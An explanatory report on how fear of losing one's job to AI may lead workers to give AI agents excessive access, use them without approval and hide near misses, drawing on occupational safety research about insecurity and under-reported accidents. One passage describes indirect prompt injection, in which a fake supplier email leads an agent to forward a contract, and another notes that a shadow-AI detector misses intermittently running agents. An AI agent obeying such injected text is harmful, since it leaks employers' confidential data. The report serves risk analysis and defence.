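# Job insecurity and the unsafe use of AI agents by individual workers

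## What does it mean for a worker to adopt an AI agent unsafely?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a browser, an email account or a shell (the program that runs typed commands on a computer). Programmers adopted agents first, and analysts, marketers and managers are now starting to use them. Some of these workers fear losing their jobs to AI. Since about 2001, psychologists have studied how fear of job loss affects how well people follow safety rules, mainly in workplaces where the danger is physical injury. Few researchers have directly tested whether this fear also affects how people use AI agents. Most of the relevant evidence concerns accidents, office security rules or chatbots, so applying it to agents requires some inference.

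A hypothetical employee works in the purchasing department of a company that has just announced layoffs. They spend most of their time comparing suppliers' quotes with old contracts on a shared drive and writing back. They suspect that whoever answers slowest will be laid off next. One evening, without asking anyone, they sign up for an agent, connect it to their work mailbox and the shared drive, and tell it to clear the backlog. The backlog disappears, and nothing bad happens that week.

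### An agent acts with its user's privileges

The employee could have pasted the suppliers' emails into a chatbot instead. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, describes the difference this way: "A chatbot answers; an agent acts." An agent works in a loop. The model produces an output that names an action, such as searching the mailbox for one supplier's messages. The surrounding program runs the search and feeds the result back to the model, which then names the next action, such as opening the contract, comparing the prices or writing a reply. The loop continues until the model's output ends the task. The employee may see only the first instruction and the finished replies.

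Canale and Soulis use "agent" for anything that connects to a language model, runs such a loop and has tools that act on its surroundings. This includes home-made scripts of a few dozen lines as well as commercial products. Some agents, such as the open-source OpenClaw, can also run commands and scripts on the user's computer.

The agent in the purchasing department works through the employee's account rather than its own, so it can do what the employee can do there. The same is true of much of the software that links agents to other programs. Canale and Soulis cite the documentation of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such links, which states that a local server "runs with your user account permissions".

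Chatbots carry risks too. Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to one. But an agent can expose anything its account can reach, while a chatbot can expose only what the employee pastes in. An agent can also act on a mistake, for example by sending an email, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until a person uses it.

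### Access and least privilege

Access means the files, accounts, credentials and powers to act that a worker lets an agent use. Security specialists have a rule called least privilege, under which a person or program gets only the access its task requires. To clear the purchasing backlog, the agent only needs to read supplier correspondence and one folder of contracts, and to save drafts. But the employee gave it the whole mailbox, including the power to send and delete, and every folder the employee can open. If the employee has been at the company for some years, those folders might include an old salary spreadsheet or another team's client files.

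All of that surplus is excessive access, meaning access beyond what the task needs or what the employer has approved. An employee can grant it without being reckless. The company set up the account for a person who does many tasks and uses some judgement about which folders to open. An agent using the account gets the same access for a single task. Narrowing that access would require a separate account, a copied folder or a request to the IT department, and this employee is short of time and does not want to draw attention.

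Government advice on agents stresses this point. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on May 1 with five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), lists permissions to interact with tools, users and systems among the key attributes of an agent, along with its goals and its model. The agencies advise against giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and would ideally limit them to low-risk tasks, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. Giving an agent access to a mailbox full of confidential supplier prices is doubtful by that standard, whether or not anyone approved it.

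Mailboxes are also risky because strangers can write to them. In an indirect prompt injection attack, the model treats text that the agent retrieves, such as an incoming email, as an instruction. For example, a fake supplier's email could get the agent to forward a contract. How much the attacker gains depends on which folders the agent can open and whether it can send mail. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports a more general warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that anyone who exploits a flaw in an agent could gain the data, services and privileges that the agent legitimately held.

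### Four unsafe behaviours

Excessive access is only one thing the purchasing employee might do wrong. The table lists four behaviours, using a slightly extended version of the same example.

| Behaviour | What it means | In the purchasing department |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive access | The agent can reach or do more than the task needs or the employer has approved | The agent can send, delete and open every folder, for a job that needs drafts and one folder |
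| Use without approval | The worker uses an agent for work, or connects it to company systems, without the employer's agreement | The employee asks nobody |
| Acting on unchecked results | The worker relies on the agent's output, or lets it take effect, without reviewing it | The employee reads the first ten replies closely, then lets the agent send the rest |
| Concealment | The worker keeps the use of AI, or what the AI did, from the employer | The agent attaches one supplier's price list to a draft for a competitor; the employee notices in time and tells no one |

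The misplaced price list is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The employer would want to know about it, because the next person with the same setup may not notice the mistake in time.

Security specialists call the use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval shadow AI. The name comes from shadow IT, the much older practice of using software that the IT department has not approved. Canale and Soulis describe shadow IT as largely well-intentioned, since people adopt tools to get their work done, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Spotlight artificial intelligence in the workplace* likewise attributes shadow AI to employees trying to work faster. The NCSC adds that it can arise where security policy fails to meet the needs of the business. Because none of these explanations depends on workers fearing replacement, the number of unapproved agents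 in a company is very weak evidence of that fear. Any study of the link between job insecurity and shadow AI has to compare workers who fear replacement with workers who do not.

Approval is also a poor measure of safety. If the employee had used an unapproved agent to collect public tender notices from the web, without connecting it to a company account, they would have broken a rule but put almost nothing at risk. Conversely, an IT department can approve an agent and give it far too much access. Information Security Buzz describes a scenario from the joint guidance in which organisations grant agents extensive access to finance, email and internal repositories, and malicious parties then misuse the agents' identities. Even when an approved agent is well restricted, an employee can still send out its drafts without reading them. Surveys that record only whether a tool was approved miss these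 cases.

### Job insecurity and fear of replacement

Job insecurity is a worker's perception that they may lose their job or valued features of it. Shoss (2018), in *Addressing Job Insecurity in the 21st Century*, defines it as "a perceived threat to the continuity and stability of employment". It differs from job loss because the worker still has the job but its future is uncertain. It is also subjective. *On the Reciprocal Relationship between Quantitative and Qualitative Job Insecurity and Outcomes* notes that some employees feel insecure in a stable workplace while others feel secure under a real threat. Fear of replacement is job insecurity that a worker attributes to AI or other automation.

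Researchers distinguish fear of losing the job (quantitative insecurity) from fear of losing what makes it worth having, such as skills, pay or a career path (qualitative insecurity). AI can cause the second without the first. The purchasing employee might expect to keep the job but at a lower grade, spending the day approving an agent's letters. Probst, Petitta and colleagues (2018) note in *Safety-Related Moral Disengagement in Response to Job Insecurity* that the vast majority of studies have measured only the threat of losing the job, which leaves much less known about how people behave when they keep the job but it gets worse.

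Shoss also distinguishes threats to a position from threats to the person who holds it, a distinction that fits AI well. A position is at risk whoever holds it when, for example, a company plans to automate all of purchasing. A person is at risk when they perform poorly or cannot keep up. An employee who expects the whole department to close has little to gain from answering emails faster. The incentive to use an agent should be stronger for an employee who expects the company to keep only its three quickest buyers, because working faster could save their job.

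Psychologists also distinguish believing that a job loss is likely, which they call cognitive insecurity, from worrying about it, which they call affective insecurity. A worker with savings and good prospects elsewhere may think the job will probably go without worrying much, while another may think the loss is unlikely but worry about it constantly. *Measurement invariance of cognitive and affective job insecurity* (Görgens-Ekermans, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2024) tested separate scales for the two on workers in China, Italy, South Africa and the United States, and concluded that future studies should include both.

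Recent American polls have measured both workers' belief that they will lose their jobs to technology and their worry about it. In February 2026 the polling firm Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees, and 18% said it was very or somewhat likely that AI or automation would eliminate their job within five years. The share was 23% among those whose employer had adopted AI (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. The polls differ in wording and date, so the gap between 18% and 27% is not a clean measure of how many workers worry about losing their job without believing it is likely. Fewer workers are strongly convinced, with only 3% to 4% calling the loss of their job very likely in most waves of a Gallup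 panel study (Makridis, *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*).

The share of workers who report losing a job to AI is even lower. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a survey of 1,250 employed US adults in summer 2026, and about 3% said this had happened to them since 2023, according to Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). The survey left out people who were out of work at the time, so the true share is probably higher. But perceived insecurity is what matters for behaviour at work, and far more people feel insecure than have lost a job to AI.

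### From fear to a risk the employer cannot see

The claim that fear of replacement makes agents more dangerous at work is really a chain of four claims:

1. Fear of losing the job raises the stakes of looking productive.
2. To look productive, the worker adopts an agent and gives it wide access.
3. The worker hides the agent, and any near miss, from the employer.
4. The employer cannot correct a risk that it does not see.

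Each link can hold or fail separately. If, for illustration, each of the first three links held for half of the people who reached it, one frightened worker in eight would end up with a hidden agent that has too much access. That could still be a lot of agents in a large company, but most frightened workers would not have one. Harm can also occur without the whole chain, because an attacker can exploit an over-connected mailbox whether or not its owner was afraid.

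General research on job insecurity gives some support to the first link. Shoss reports evidence that insecure employees act in ways they believe decision-makers will reward, which she calls job preservation strategies. Zillman (2026), in *Fewer than 1 in 4 workers feel their job is safe*, quotes her on staff who talk too much in meetings, flood colleagues with messages and work "really hard to look busy". Hans De Witte, a work psychologist at KU Leuven, told Zillman that insecure people tend to withdraw and that their performance falls. Both accounts can be true, since people can look busy without doing good work. But someone who has withdrawn may not bother to use an agent. Employers may also reward things other than speed. Shoss cites a 2004 study in which insecure employees behaved more safely the more their organisation rewarded and supported safety.

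At the second link, a frightened worker has other options. Shoss's research suggests that people who fear for their jobs want to avoid risk, which for some will mean avoiding unfamiliar software. Zillman also mentions reports of employees who refuse to use their company's AI, or misuse it to make it look ineffective. Here too, AI use may cause the fear rather than result from it. Frequent AI users in Makridis's study were more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear losing their jobs, and he attributes at least part of that difference to the use itself. If a survey found more agent use among frightened workers, the agents could have caused the fear.

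The evidence for the third link comes largely from research into accidents. Probst and colleagues cite a study of American and Italian employees in which job insecurity predicted failure to report accidents and injuries. Workers might not hide AI agents in the same way, because skill with AI can help a career. About 9% of the workers in Dixon's survey said they had earned a promotion or advancement related to AI. Fear of losing their job might therefore lead the purchasing employee to show the agent to a manager. They would have more reason to hide it if the company banned such tools, or if they thought showing it would prove that the company no longer needed a buyer.

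ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* takes its title from the NCSC's version of the fourth link. Canale and Soulis make the same argument from a study of 27 shadow systems. Organisations phased out, replaced or took over these systems, but they had to find them first. An organisation can look for agents without waiting for workers to disclose them. Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers and tried it on 12 synthetic agents, and it caught every one in most runs. It did much worse with an agent that ran only now and then, detecting it in about one scan in three. The detector is also designed never to read content. In the purchasing department, it might show the company that an agent was running on the employee's laptop, but it would not find the price list that nearly went to a competitor.

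## Do insecure workers cut safety corners?

Most studies have found that insecure workers do cut safety corners, although the average difference is modest and some workplaces show none. The studies in this section concern physical safety, mainly in factories. They usually measure safety compliance, which means following the prescribed safety procedures in one's own job. Researchers asked workers whether they wore their protective equipment, whether they bent the rules and whether they had been hurt, but did not ask about office security rules, chatbots or agents.

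### Two poultry plants in 1999

In 1999 Tahira Probst, a psychologist at Washington State University Vancouver, and Ty Brubaker surveyed 237 workers at two poultry-processing plants that were cutting jobs. One plant had laid off an entire shift and was rumoured to be closing. The other was replacing its swing shift with a night shift, so workers who could not work nights, such as single parents without childcare, expected to lose their jobs. ABC News' *Downsizing Linked to Worker Injury* (2001) describes the work as cutting up chickens with sharp tools, removing feathers with boiling water and packing the meat in the cold. Both plants expected to produce as much as before with fewer people.

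The workers answered one survey just after the announcements and another six months later. Those who feared for their jobs knew less about the safety rules, and they said they were less motivated to follow them and complied with them less. They also had more injuries to their wrists, arms and hands. In an interview for *Job insecurity can have an impact on worker safety* (2001), Probst recalled that many employees had admitted taking shortcuts to keep production numbers up.

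In Probst and Brubaker's analysis, insecure workers were less satisfied with their jobs, knew less about safety, and had less extrinsic motivation to comply, meaning that they were less likely to expect any gain from following the rules. Workers with less knowledge and motivation complied less, and those who complied less had more accidents. Probst notes in *Safety and Insecurity* (2004) that the pattern held in two analyses of a single point in time and in one that ran across the six months.

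Surveys like this don't establish the direction of cause. Accidents could be causing the insecurity, since workers with poor safety records have good reason to expect to lose their jobs first. Injuries may also make horse racing staff worry about work. *Is Injury an Occupational Hazard for Horseracing Staff?* found that staff who had suffered a spinal fracture, a concussion or a broken leg or foot in the previous year were more likely to feel insecure about their future employment.

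### Threatening people with layoffs in a laboratory

To find out whether job insecurity leads to unsafe work or the reverse, Probst ran an experiment, published in 2002, in which she threatened some participants with layoffs from a simulated job and left others secure. Since she decided who faced the threat, a participant's bad safety record could not have caused it. The threatened group broke more safety rules and produced lower-quality work. Probst summarizes this line of research on Washington State University's *Economic Stress and Job Insecurity*, where she writes that people threatened with layoffs put more energy into production at the expense of safety and quality.

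This experiment is the best evidence that insecurity can cause rule-breaking, but a simulated job differs from a real one in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Participants do not stand to lose a home or a pension, so their fear is presumably much weaker than that of workers in a poultry plant. But they may be more tempted to break safety rules, because researchers cannot expose them to serious danger. The experiment also could not show what happens when insecurity lasts for months.

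For a later simulation of this kind, Probst, Stewart and colleagues (2007), in *Productivity, counterproductive and creativity*, recruited 104 students. Their average age was 30, so many had probably held real jobs. According to Washington State Magazine's *Closing minds* (2009), the students spent two hours as copy editors for a mock newspaper. The researchers explained the job and its benefits, and rewarded good editing with lottery tickets for real money. Halfway through, some students learned from an urgent memo that half of them would be laid off based on performance, and that those dismissed would have to return their tickets and spend the rest of the session filling out paperwork.

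The threatened students edited more but did worse on a puzzle that the researchers told them had no bearing on their jobs. Each student was given a box of tacks and had to fix a candle to the wall so that no wax dripped on the floor. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Some 55% of the threatened students failed to find it, compared with 35% of the others. If the two groups were about the same size, that is a difference of roughly ten people, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

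This experiment did not measure safety behaviour, but it supports part of the explanation for the poultry plants, that a threat of layoffs can push workers to put their effort into whatever seems likely to save their jobs. The memo explicitly told students that performance would decide who stayed, while real employers are often vaguer.

The same paper includes a survey of 144 employees at five organisations, including two schools and a dental clinic. Insecure employees scored lower on a creativity test but reported fewer counterproductive behaviours (acts that harm the employer). This doesn't fit well with the idea that corner-cutting is a kind of revenge. People who want to keep their jobs may behave better where their manager can see but skip steps that nobody checks. But University of Michigan's *When job insecurity leads to sabotage* (2016) reports work by Sue Ashford and colleagues in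 which insecure employees, under certain conditions, took supplies or falsified their expenses.

### A glass factory where the link did not appear

Probst's 2004 paper cites a British study as evidence that insecure workers can be safer than secure ones. The study's own conclusions are more cautious. In *Designing a Safer Workplace*, Parker, Axtell and Turner (2001) surveyed 161 machine operators, technicians and other operational staff twice, 18 months apart, at two sites of a glass manufacturer in the north of England. The company was cutting staff because orders were falling, and fear of redundancy was quite high. The company was also trying hard to improve safety, with new safety training, a reorganised safety committee and a campaign to get people to wear protective equipment. Reported accidents fell from 43 a month in 1997 to 31 in 1998.

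The survey measured safe working with three statements, about always wearing protective equipment, bending the rules when it seems safe, and being more flexible about procedures when the boss is away. Parker and her co-authors expected secure workers to score better, but they found no significant effect of job security, whether they tested it alone or together with other features of the job. But workers who had supportive supervisors at the first survey worked more safely 18 months later.

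The result that Probst cites appeared only when the analysis also held constant how committed each worker felt to the company. Two opposing tendencies seem to have been at work:

- Secure workers felt more committed (a coefficient of 0.20), and committed workers behaved more safely (0.37). Multiplying the two gives a small benefit from security of about 0.07.
- Among workers with equal commitment and otherwise similar jobs, the more secure ones behaved less safely (−0.22).

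These add up to about −0.15, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 161. Parker and colleagues suggest that insecure workers may have taken extra care because they feared a poor accident record would get them made redundant. They also warn that the finding could be due to chance, given the small sample and many variables, and that nobody should draw conclusions from it until a larger study has replicated it.

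The glass factory findings are weak evidence that fear makes people safer, but better evidence that it does not always make them less safe. These workers had plenty of reason to worry about their jobs, yet the expected drop in compliance did not occur.

### Safety climate as an explanation

Probst thought the poultry plants and the glass factory differed because their employers seemed to care about different things. Employees who are afraid of losing their jobs look for clues about which behaviour will save them. At the poultry plants, workers saw that output had to stay the same with fewer people. At the glass factory, management was running a visible safety drive, so workers could reasonably think that an accident would count against them in the next round of cuts.

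Psychologists use the term "safety climate" for employees' shared view of how much their organisation values safety compared with output. Dov Zohar introduced the idea in 1980. Questionnaires measuring it typically cover how much managers prioritise safety, how openly people can talk about it, how good the training is and whether the procedures prevent accidents.

To test her explanation, Probst surveyed 136 production employees of a manufacturer in the US Pacific Northwest. On average, they rated meeting production schedules as more important to the company (4.33 out of 5) than employee safety and health (3.66). But the company's 14 workgroups differed significantly in their view of the safety climate, perhaps because workers learn what a company values mainly from their own supervisor. Probst could therefore compare people who worked for the same employer but saw its priorities differently.

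On its own, insecurity correlated with lower compliance (−0.24) and more near misses (0.32). Probst ran a regression to test how insecurity, safety climate and the combination of the two related to six outcomes, ranging from safety knowledge to injuries. An F value compares the variation that a factor explains with the amount expected by chance, so a value near 1 is weak evidence of an effect. The F value was 1.26 for insecurity, which is not significant, and 5.32 for the combination of insecurity and climate, which chance would produce less than once in a thousand times.

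Statisticians call such a combined effect an interaction, meaning that the effect of one thing depends on the level of another. For example, worn tyres make little difference on a dry road but a lot on ice, so averaging over all weather might make tyre wear seem unimportant.

In the factory, the link between job insecurity and near misses varied with the safety climate. If Probst centred her scores on their averages, as is usual in this kind of analysis, each step up in insecurity went with about 0.6 more near misses a year where the climate was average. It went with about 1.5 more where the climate was one step weaker than average, and slightly fewer near misses where it was one step stronger. A strong climate seems to have cancelled most of the harm, but the study gives little reason to think that insecurity made workers in such a climate safer.

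This result calls for caution because it comes from one survey at one company, and Probst did not change the safety climate to see what would happen. All the answers came from the workers, and those who felt insecure also tended to rate the safety climate as poor (a correlation of −0.46). Someone who is fed up with an employer might rate everything poorly. Probst argues that people tend to play down their own accidents and violations, which would make the true link stronger than the measured one. That could well be right on average, but workers who fear for their jobs may play them down more than others do. Her accident question counted only accidents that the worker had reported to a supervisor, so a group that reported fewer of its accidents would have looked safer than it was.

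The glass factory result was so uncertain that there was less conflicting evidence to reconcile than Probst supposed. However, the interaction she found does not depend on that result. All six outcomes followed the same pattern, which also fits Shoss's evidence on job preservation strategies.

### How fear might lead to a broken rule

The simplest explanation is that workers trade safety for output. Following a safety procedure usually takes time, and managers see output but rarely see the accidents that a procedure prevents. Probst and colleagues' study of moral disengagement cites 2007 research in which employees thought that focusing on productivity would protect their jobs better than focusing on safety. Because an employer can press for both, *Multilevel Job Demands and Resources* treats production pressure and safety climate as separate. It also notes that workers who say they put safety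 first may still do whatever the organisation rewards.

Office workers describe a similar pressure to work quickly. In interviews for *Employees Perceptions of Job Insecurity and Performance*, a lawyer said uncertainty about his job made him try to get things done faster. A human resources manager said uncertainty about hers frightened her into proving she was productive, but she also wanted to make as few errors as possible. Her answer suggests that fear can make people more careful when mistakes are visible.

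Insecure workers may also forget safety rules, whereas the trade-off account assumes that they decide to break them. A worker who is worrying about the mortgage has less attention left for the machine. An occupational health manager quoted in *Downsizing and layoffs affect health, safety of those who stay* (2007) had seen more cuts and other injuries at her site during layoffs, but did not claim to know why: "Whether it's because they're distracted or depressed, they get injured."

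In *Production Pressure, Cognitive Failures, and Injuries Under an Insecure Job Climate*, Lee, Tomas and colleagues (2023) tested this idea by surveying 176 US workers in hazardous jobs twice, one month apart. They recruited the workers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The first survey asked about pressure to produce and about lapses of memory, attention and action, such as forgetting which materials a task requires. It also asked whether many people at the workplace were anxious about things like their career development. The researchers call this a job insecurity climate because it covers colleagues' fears as well as the respondent's own.

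Workers under more production pressure had more safety lapses, and workers with more lapses reported more types of injury. Shared job insecurity made this worse. The lapses accounted for about half an extra type of injury for a typical difference in production pressure where shared insecurity was low, and about one and a half where it was high.

Although the study's two surveys were a month apart, the second asked about injuries over the past year, so most of the period it covered came before the first. Respondents ticked an average of 5.8 types of injury out of 16, which seems very high. In Probst's factory, only 13% of workers reported a workplace injury in the past year and 23% a repetitive motion injury. The measures of pressure, shared insecurity and lapses were also highly correlated (0.74 to 0.79). When the analysis controlled for pressure and shared insecurity, a worker's own insecurity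 was associated with slightly fewer lapses. The results are consistent with the idea that shared insecurity distracts workers, but they are weak evidence for it.

### Excusing one's own rule-breaking

People who think of themselves as responsible need a way to justify breaking a safety rule. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people excuse conduct that violates their own standards. A worker might decide that the danger is exaggerated, that safety is the supervisor's job or that nobody else follows the rule either. Job insecurity can add another excuse. Many employees feel they owe the company hard work and loyalty in return for a steady job, and if the company stops providing that stability, they may feel less obliged to keep their side of the bargain.

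The 2018 study by Probst and colleagues tested this on workers whose jobs exposed them to hazards, again through Mechanical Turk. The 398 people who completed both surveys reported their job insecurity in the first. In the second, a month later, they reported their compliance with safety rules and how far they agreed with excuses for breaking them, such as that safety checks are useless because most machines will eventually malfunction. Workers who had feared losing their jobs agreed more with the excuses and reported complying less. In the study's model, the excuses account for about two thirds of the link between fear of job loss and compliance, and a little under half of the link between fear that the job will get worse and compliance. Both shares may be too high because people reported their excuses and their compliance in the same survey. Someone who has just admitted to skipping risk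 assessments might well then agree that safety checks are pointless.

The researchers also asked how much support people felt they had from their organisation and supervisor. They thought support might soften the effect of insecurity, or might worsen it by making the insecurity feel like a betrayal. The results fit the second possibility better. The link between fear of job loss and excuses was roughly three times as strong among people who felt well supported by their organisation as among those who felt poorly supported, apparently because workers who had never expected much from their employer had less to feel betrayed about. The evidence was weaker for supervisor support, and for fear of losing the job itself, the effect of supervisor support on compliance was not clearly different from zero.

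Workers who felt supported still complied more with safety rules on average, and those with supportive supervisors made fewer excuses. An earlier study by Huang and colleagues (2017) found that a good relationship with a supervisor weakened the link between insecurity and moral disengagement, so it is still unclear whether support weakens or strengthens that link. Probst and her co-authors suggest that the answer may depend on communication. They cite a 2014 study which found that, when communication was poor, highly insecure employees had eight times as many accidents as those with little insecurity.

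The finding is also compatible with the one about safety climate. The support questions were about whether the organisation cared about the worker's well-being, while the safety climate questions were about whether it cared about safety. An employer can be kind to its staff without giving them reason to think that safe work will help them keep their jobs.

### How large and how consistent is the effect?

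The correlation between insecurity and safety compliance was −0.24 in Probst's factory and between −0.27 and −0.29 in the 2018 study, so insecurity accounts for about 6% to 8% of the differences in compliance between workers. If a company split its workforce into a more insecure half and a less insecure half, a correlation of −0.27 would mean that about 59% of the more insecure half fell below the typical level of compliance, compared with about 41% of the other half. A gap of that size would matter to a safety manager with a large workforce, but insecurity would still be a poor way to guess which individuals break the rules.

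Studies fairly consistently link job insecurity to less safe work. A 1996 study cited by Parker and colleagues found small but significant links between insecurity and accidents across a range of enterprises, and a 2006 study by Størseth found more risky behaviour among insecure workers. *Influencing mechanism of coal miners' safety compliance* cites a survey of 500 Chinese coal miners in which insecure miners tended to be more emotionally exhausted and pay less attention to safety. *A Meta-Analysis of Job Insecurity and Employee Performance*, from 2019, found that insecurity was associated with worse performance of every kind it examined, including safety, except creativity. *Impact of job insecurity on job performance* describes the links in this and another recent meta-analysis as weak to moderate.

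The pooled results differ from those of the 2007 experiment and survey on almost everything else. In the 2007 studies, insecure people produced more, solved fewer creative problems and did less to harm their employer. In the meta-analysis, insecure workers performed their tasks worse and did more harm, and insecurity had no clear link to creativity. The kind of threat may explain the difference. The students in the experiment had about an hour to save their lottery tickets by editing faster, whereas real employees may worry for years without knowing what would help. If so, workers are most likely to sacrifice safety for a burst of extra output when layoffs are close and they believe that performance will decide who stays.

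Much less is known about office and service workers. *Job insecurity and employees' safety voice behavior* covered 213 employees of service organisations during the COVID-19 pandemic and found no direct link between insecurity and speaking up about safety. Any effect was indirect and depended on whether employees felt supported and trusted the organisation. Parker and colleagues left managers, professionals and administrative staff out of their analysis of the glass manufacturer because they thought the safety issues in those jobs were likely to be quite different. Their analysis would therefore have excluded the purchasing employee with the over-connected mailbox.

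## Do insecure workers hide accidents?

An employer usually learns of a minor accident only if the injured worker reports it. When reported accidents fall, fewer people may be getting hurt or more of them may be keeping quiet, and the records don't show which. Suppose that one plant has 40 accidents in a year and its workers report 36, while another has 60 and its workers report 30. The second plant's records show fewer accidents, although more happened there. The glass factory's safety campaign may have caused the drop in reported accidents there, but some workers may have stopped reporting them.

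Evidence that insecure workers break more safety rules doesn't show whether they also hide the consequences. The research on hiding accidents is about workplace injuries, not security incidents, chatbots or agents.

Official figures miss many accidents. EUROGIP's *Estimating the level of under-reporting of accidents at work in Europe* (2017) concludes that more than one in ten accidents in EU countries in 2013 were never reported to the authorities. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* cites an estimate that Sweden's official register missed 27% of injuries in 2013, even excluding small private companies, which report less. These figures include both accidents that workers didn't report to their employer and accidents that employers didn't report to the authorities. A worker's fear of losing their job is mainly relevant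 to the first kind.

### Asking workers what they left out

Probst, Barbaranelli and Petitta (2013), in *The relationship between job insecurity and accident under-reporting*, surveyed 786 employees of 24 US organisations and 563 employees of 20 Italian ones, all in sectors where safety matters a lot. They asked the employees how many accidents they had experienced over a year and how many of those they had reported to the company. The two numbers were close among workers who felt secure. Workers who felt less secure were more likely to have had an accident, and the gap between accidents experienced and accidents reported was wider. This held in both countries, although the Italians had fewer accidents overall.

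The researchers explain the gap by saying that "employees may have a stake in maintaining a safe image at work" (quoted in Barnetson, 2013). Barnetson adds that insecurity explains it better than poor memory does. That seems right, since a worker who has forgotten an accident will leave it out of both answers.

Part of the wider gap could come from insecure workers having more accidents, rather than hiding a larger share of them. Someone who reports half of their accidents leaves one unreported if they have two, and two unreported if they have four. But people who hide an accident from their employer may also hide it from a researcher, which would make the measured gap too small.

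Earlier surveys that asked about job insecurity but not worry about money may also have overstated the effect of job insecurity. Petitta, Probst and colleagues (2020), in *Economic stress, emotional contagion and safety outcomes*, measured both in 498 US and 366 Italian employees. They were mainly studying whether anger and joy picked up from others at work affect safety by making people more or less anxious about jobs and money. Financial stress was the main route to injuries and unreported accidents, ahead of job insecurity. But the two worries are hard to separate, because losing a job is much worse for someone who is already struggling to pay the bills.

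Many workers stay silent for reasons that have little to do with either worry. In seven of the studies covered by *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, a systematic review, workers thought the injury was too minor to report or just part of the job. Others expected nothing to happen if they reported it, or wanted to keep a bonus for an accident-free record. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* cites earlier work by Probst in which 47% of eligible injuries went unreported even at organisations with a positive safety climate, compared with 81% at those with a poor one.

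### When is it worth reporting an injury?

Reported accidents tend to fall in recessions. *Are recessions good for workplace safety?* (Boone and van Ours, 2006) presents an economic model in which this happens even though work remains just as dangerous.

In one example, a factory worker stumbles with a heavy load and strains his back, but he can keep working. If he reports the injury, he gets some compensation, such as a few days off to recover, but also a reputation for having accidents. He believes that if the firm later has to cut staff, it will first dismiss people who have reported accidents. This belief affects whether he reports the injury, even if it is wrong.

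Boone and van Ours write V<sub>E</sub> for the value of holding the job with a clean record and V<sub>A</sub> for the value of holding it after reporting an accident. V<sub>A</sub> is lower because the chance of dismissal is higher. If α is the harm from the injury and γ(α) is the compensation for it, the worker reports only when

γ(α) ≥ V<sub>E</sub> − V<sub>A</sub>

More serious injuries bring more compensation, so there is a cut-off. Workers report injuries above it and keep quiet about the rest.

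A recession raises the cut-off for reporting an injury. When unemployment is high, a dismissed worker takes longer to find another job, so dismissal costs him more. Suppose the days off he would get by reporting are worth €500 to him, and reporting raises his chance of dismissal by two percentage points. If losing the job would cost him €10,000, the expected cost of reporting is €200, and he reports. If a recession raises the cost of losing the job to €40,000, the expected cost is €800, and he doesn't report the same injury.

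The purchasing employee whose agent attached a price list to the wrong draft has even less reason to speak up than an injured worker, who gets something in return for reporting. This employee would get nothing, so in the model even a tiny risk to the job would keep them silent. The model leaves out that people also report things out of conscience or concern for their colleagues.

### Deaths, which workers cannot hide

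A simpler explanation for the fall in accidents during recessions is that factories have fewer orders, so people work fewer hours at a slower pace and get hurt less. Firms also hire fewer people, and new workers have more accidents. In the EU in 1998, people who had been in their job for less than two years were 1.2 to 1.3 times as likely as the average worker to have an accident.

Boone and van Ours used fatal accidents to test whether reported injuries fall in recessions because work becomes safer or because workers hide injuries. Workers don't decide whether to report a death, so deaths should fall along with injuries if work is safer, and stay about the same if workers are hiding injuries.

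They tested this on 314 annual observations from 16 OECD countries between 1975 and 2001. Countries define accidents differently, so the analysis looked at changes within each country and allowed for national trends. The results are elasticities, which give the percentage change in accidents for each 1% change in the unemployment rate:

| | Elasticity with respect to unemployment |
|---|---|
| Non-fatal accidents | −0.32 |
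| Fatal accidents | −0.03 (not distinguishable from zero) |

If unemployment rose by a tenth, say from 5% to 5.5%, reported non-fatal accidents would fall by about 3%, while deaths would hardly change. Deaths are rare, so a study could miss a real effect on them, but the margin of error here, roughly −0.15 to 0.09, rules out an effect close to the one on non-fatal accidents.

The researchers also tested the simpler explanation and found that neither employment growth nor working hours had a clear effect on accidents of either kind. In a smaller set of standardised European data, longer hours seemed to go with more accidents, but the evidence was borderline. Deaths rose when more of the workforce was in manufacturing and construction, so the death figures do reflect real changes in danger.

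The model also predicts that generous unemployment benefits should weaken the effect, because they make dismissal less costly. The elasticity was −0.31 in countries with low benefits and −0.15 in countries with high ones. Benefits probably do not change how dangerous a machine is, so this result favours the explanation that workers hide accidents, although the two groups of countries may differ in other ways.

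One weakness of the fatal-accident test is that deaths and minor injuries often have different causes. Working faster might cause many more strained backs and cut fingers but no more falls from scaffolding. Minor injuries would then fall in a recession and deaths would not, even if everyone reported honestly. Employers could also be hiding some accidents. Boone and van Ours accept that firms may do this to avoid inspections, though they see no reason for it to vary with the economy. But a firm short of money might well be keener to avoid an inspection.

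Palali and van Ours (2017) later found a similar pattern. In *Workplace Accidents and Workplace Safety*, they studied 15 EU countries from 1995 to 2012 and concluded that workers report fewer non-fatal accidents when unemployment is high. Real differences in danger also affect accident rates. *Accidents at work in Italy* links rates across provinces to the business cycle, but also to firm size, industry mix and workforce skills.

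### Do people who report accidents lose their jobs?

In *Recessions are bad for workplace safety*, Boone, van Ours and colleagues (2011) studied what happens to individual workers who report accidents, which national statistics cannot show. They matched Austrian accident insurance records to employment records for 2000 to 2006, covering 205,170 male manual workers aged 25 to 49 at 1,256 manufacturing firms. These workers reported 64,080 accidents.

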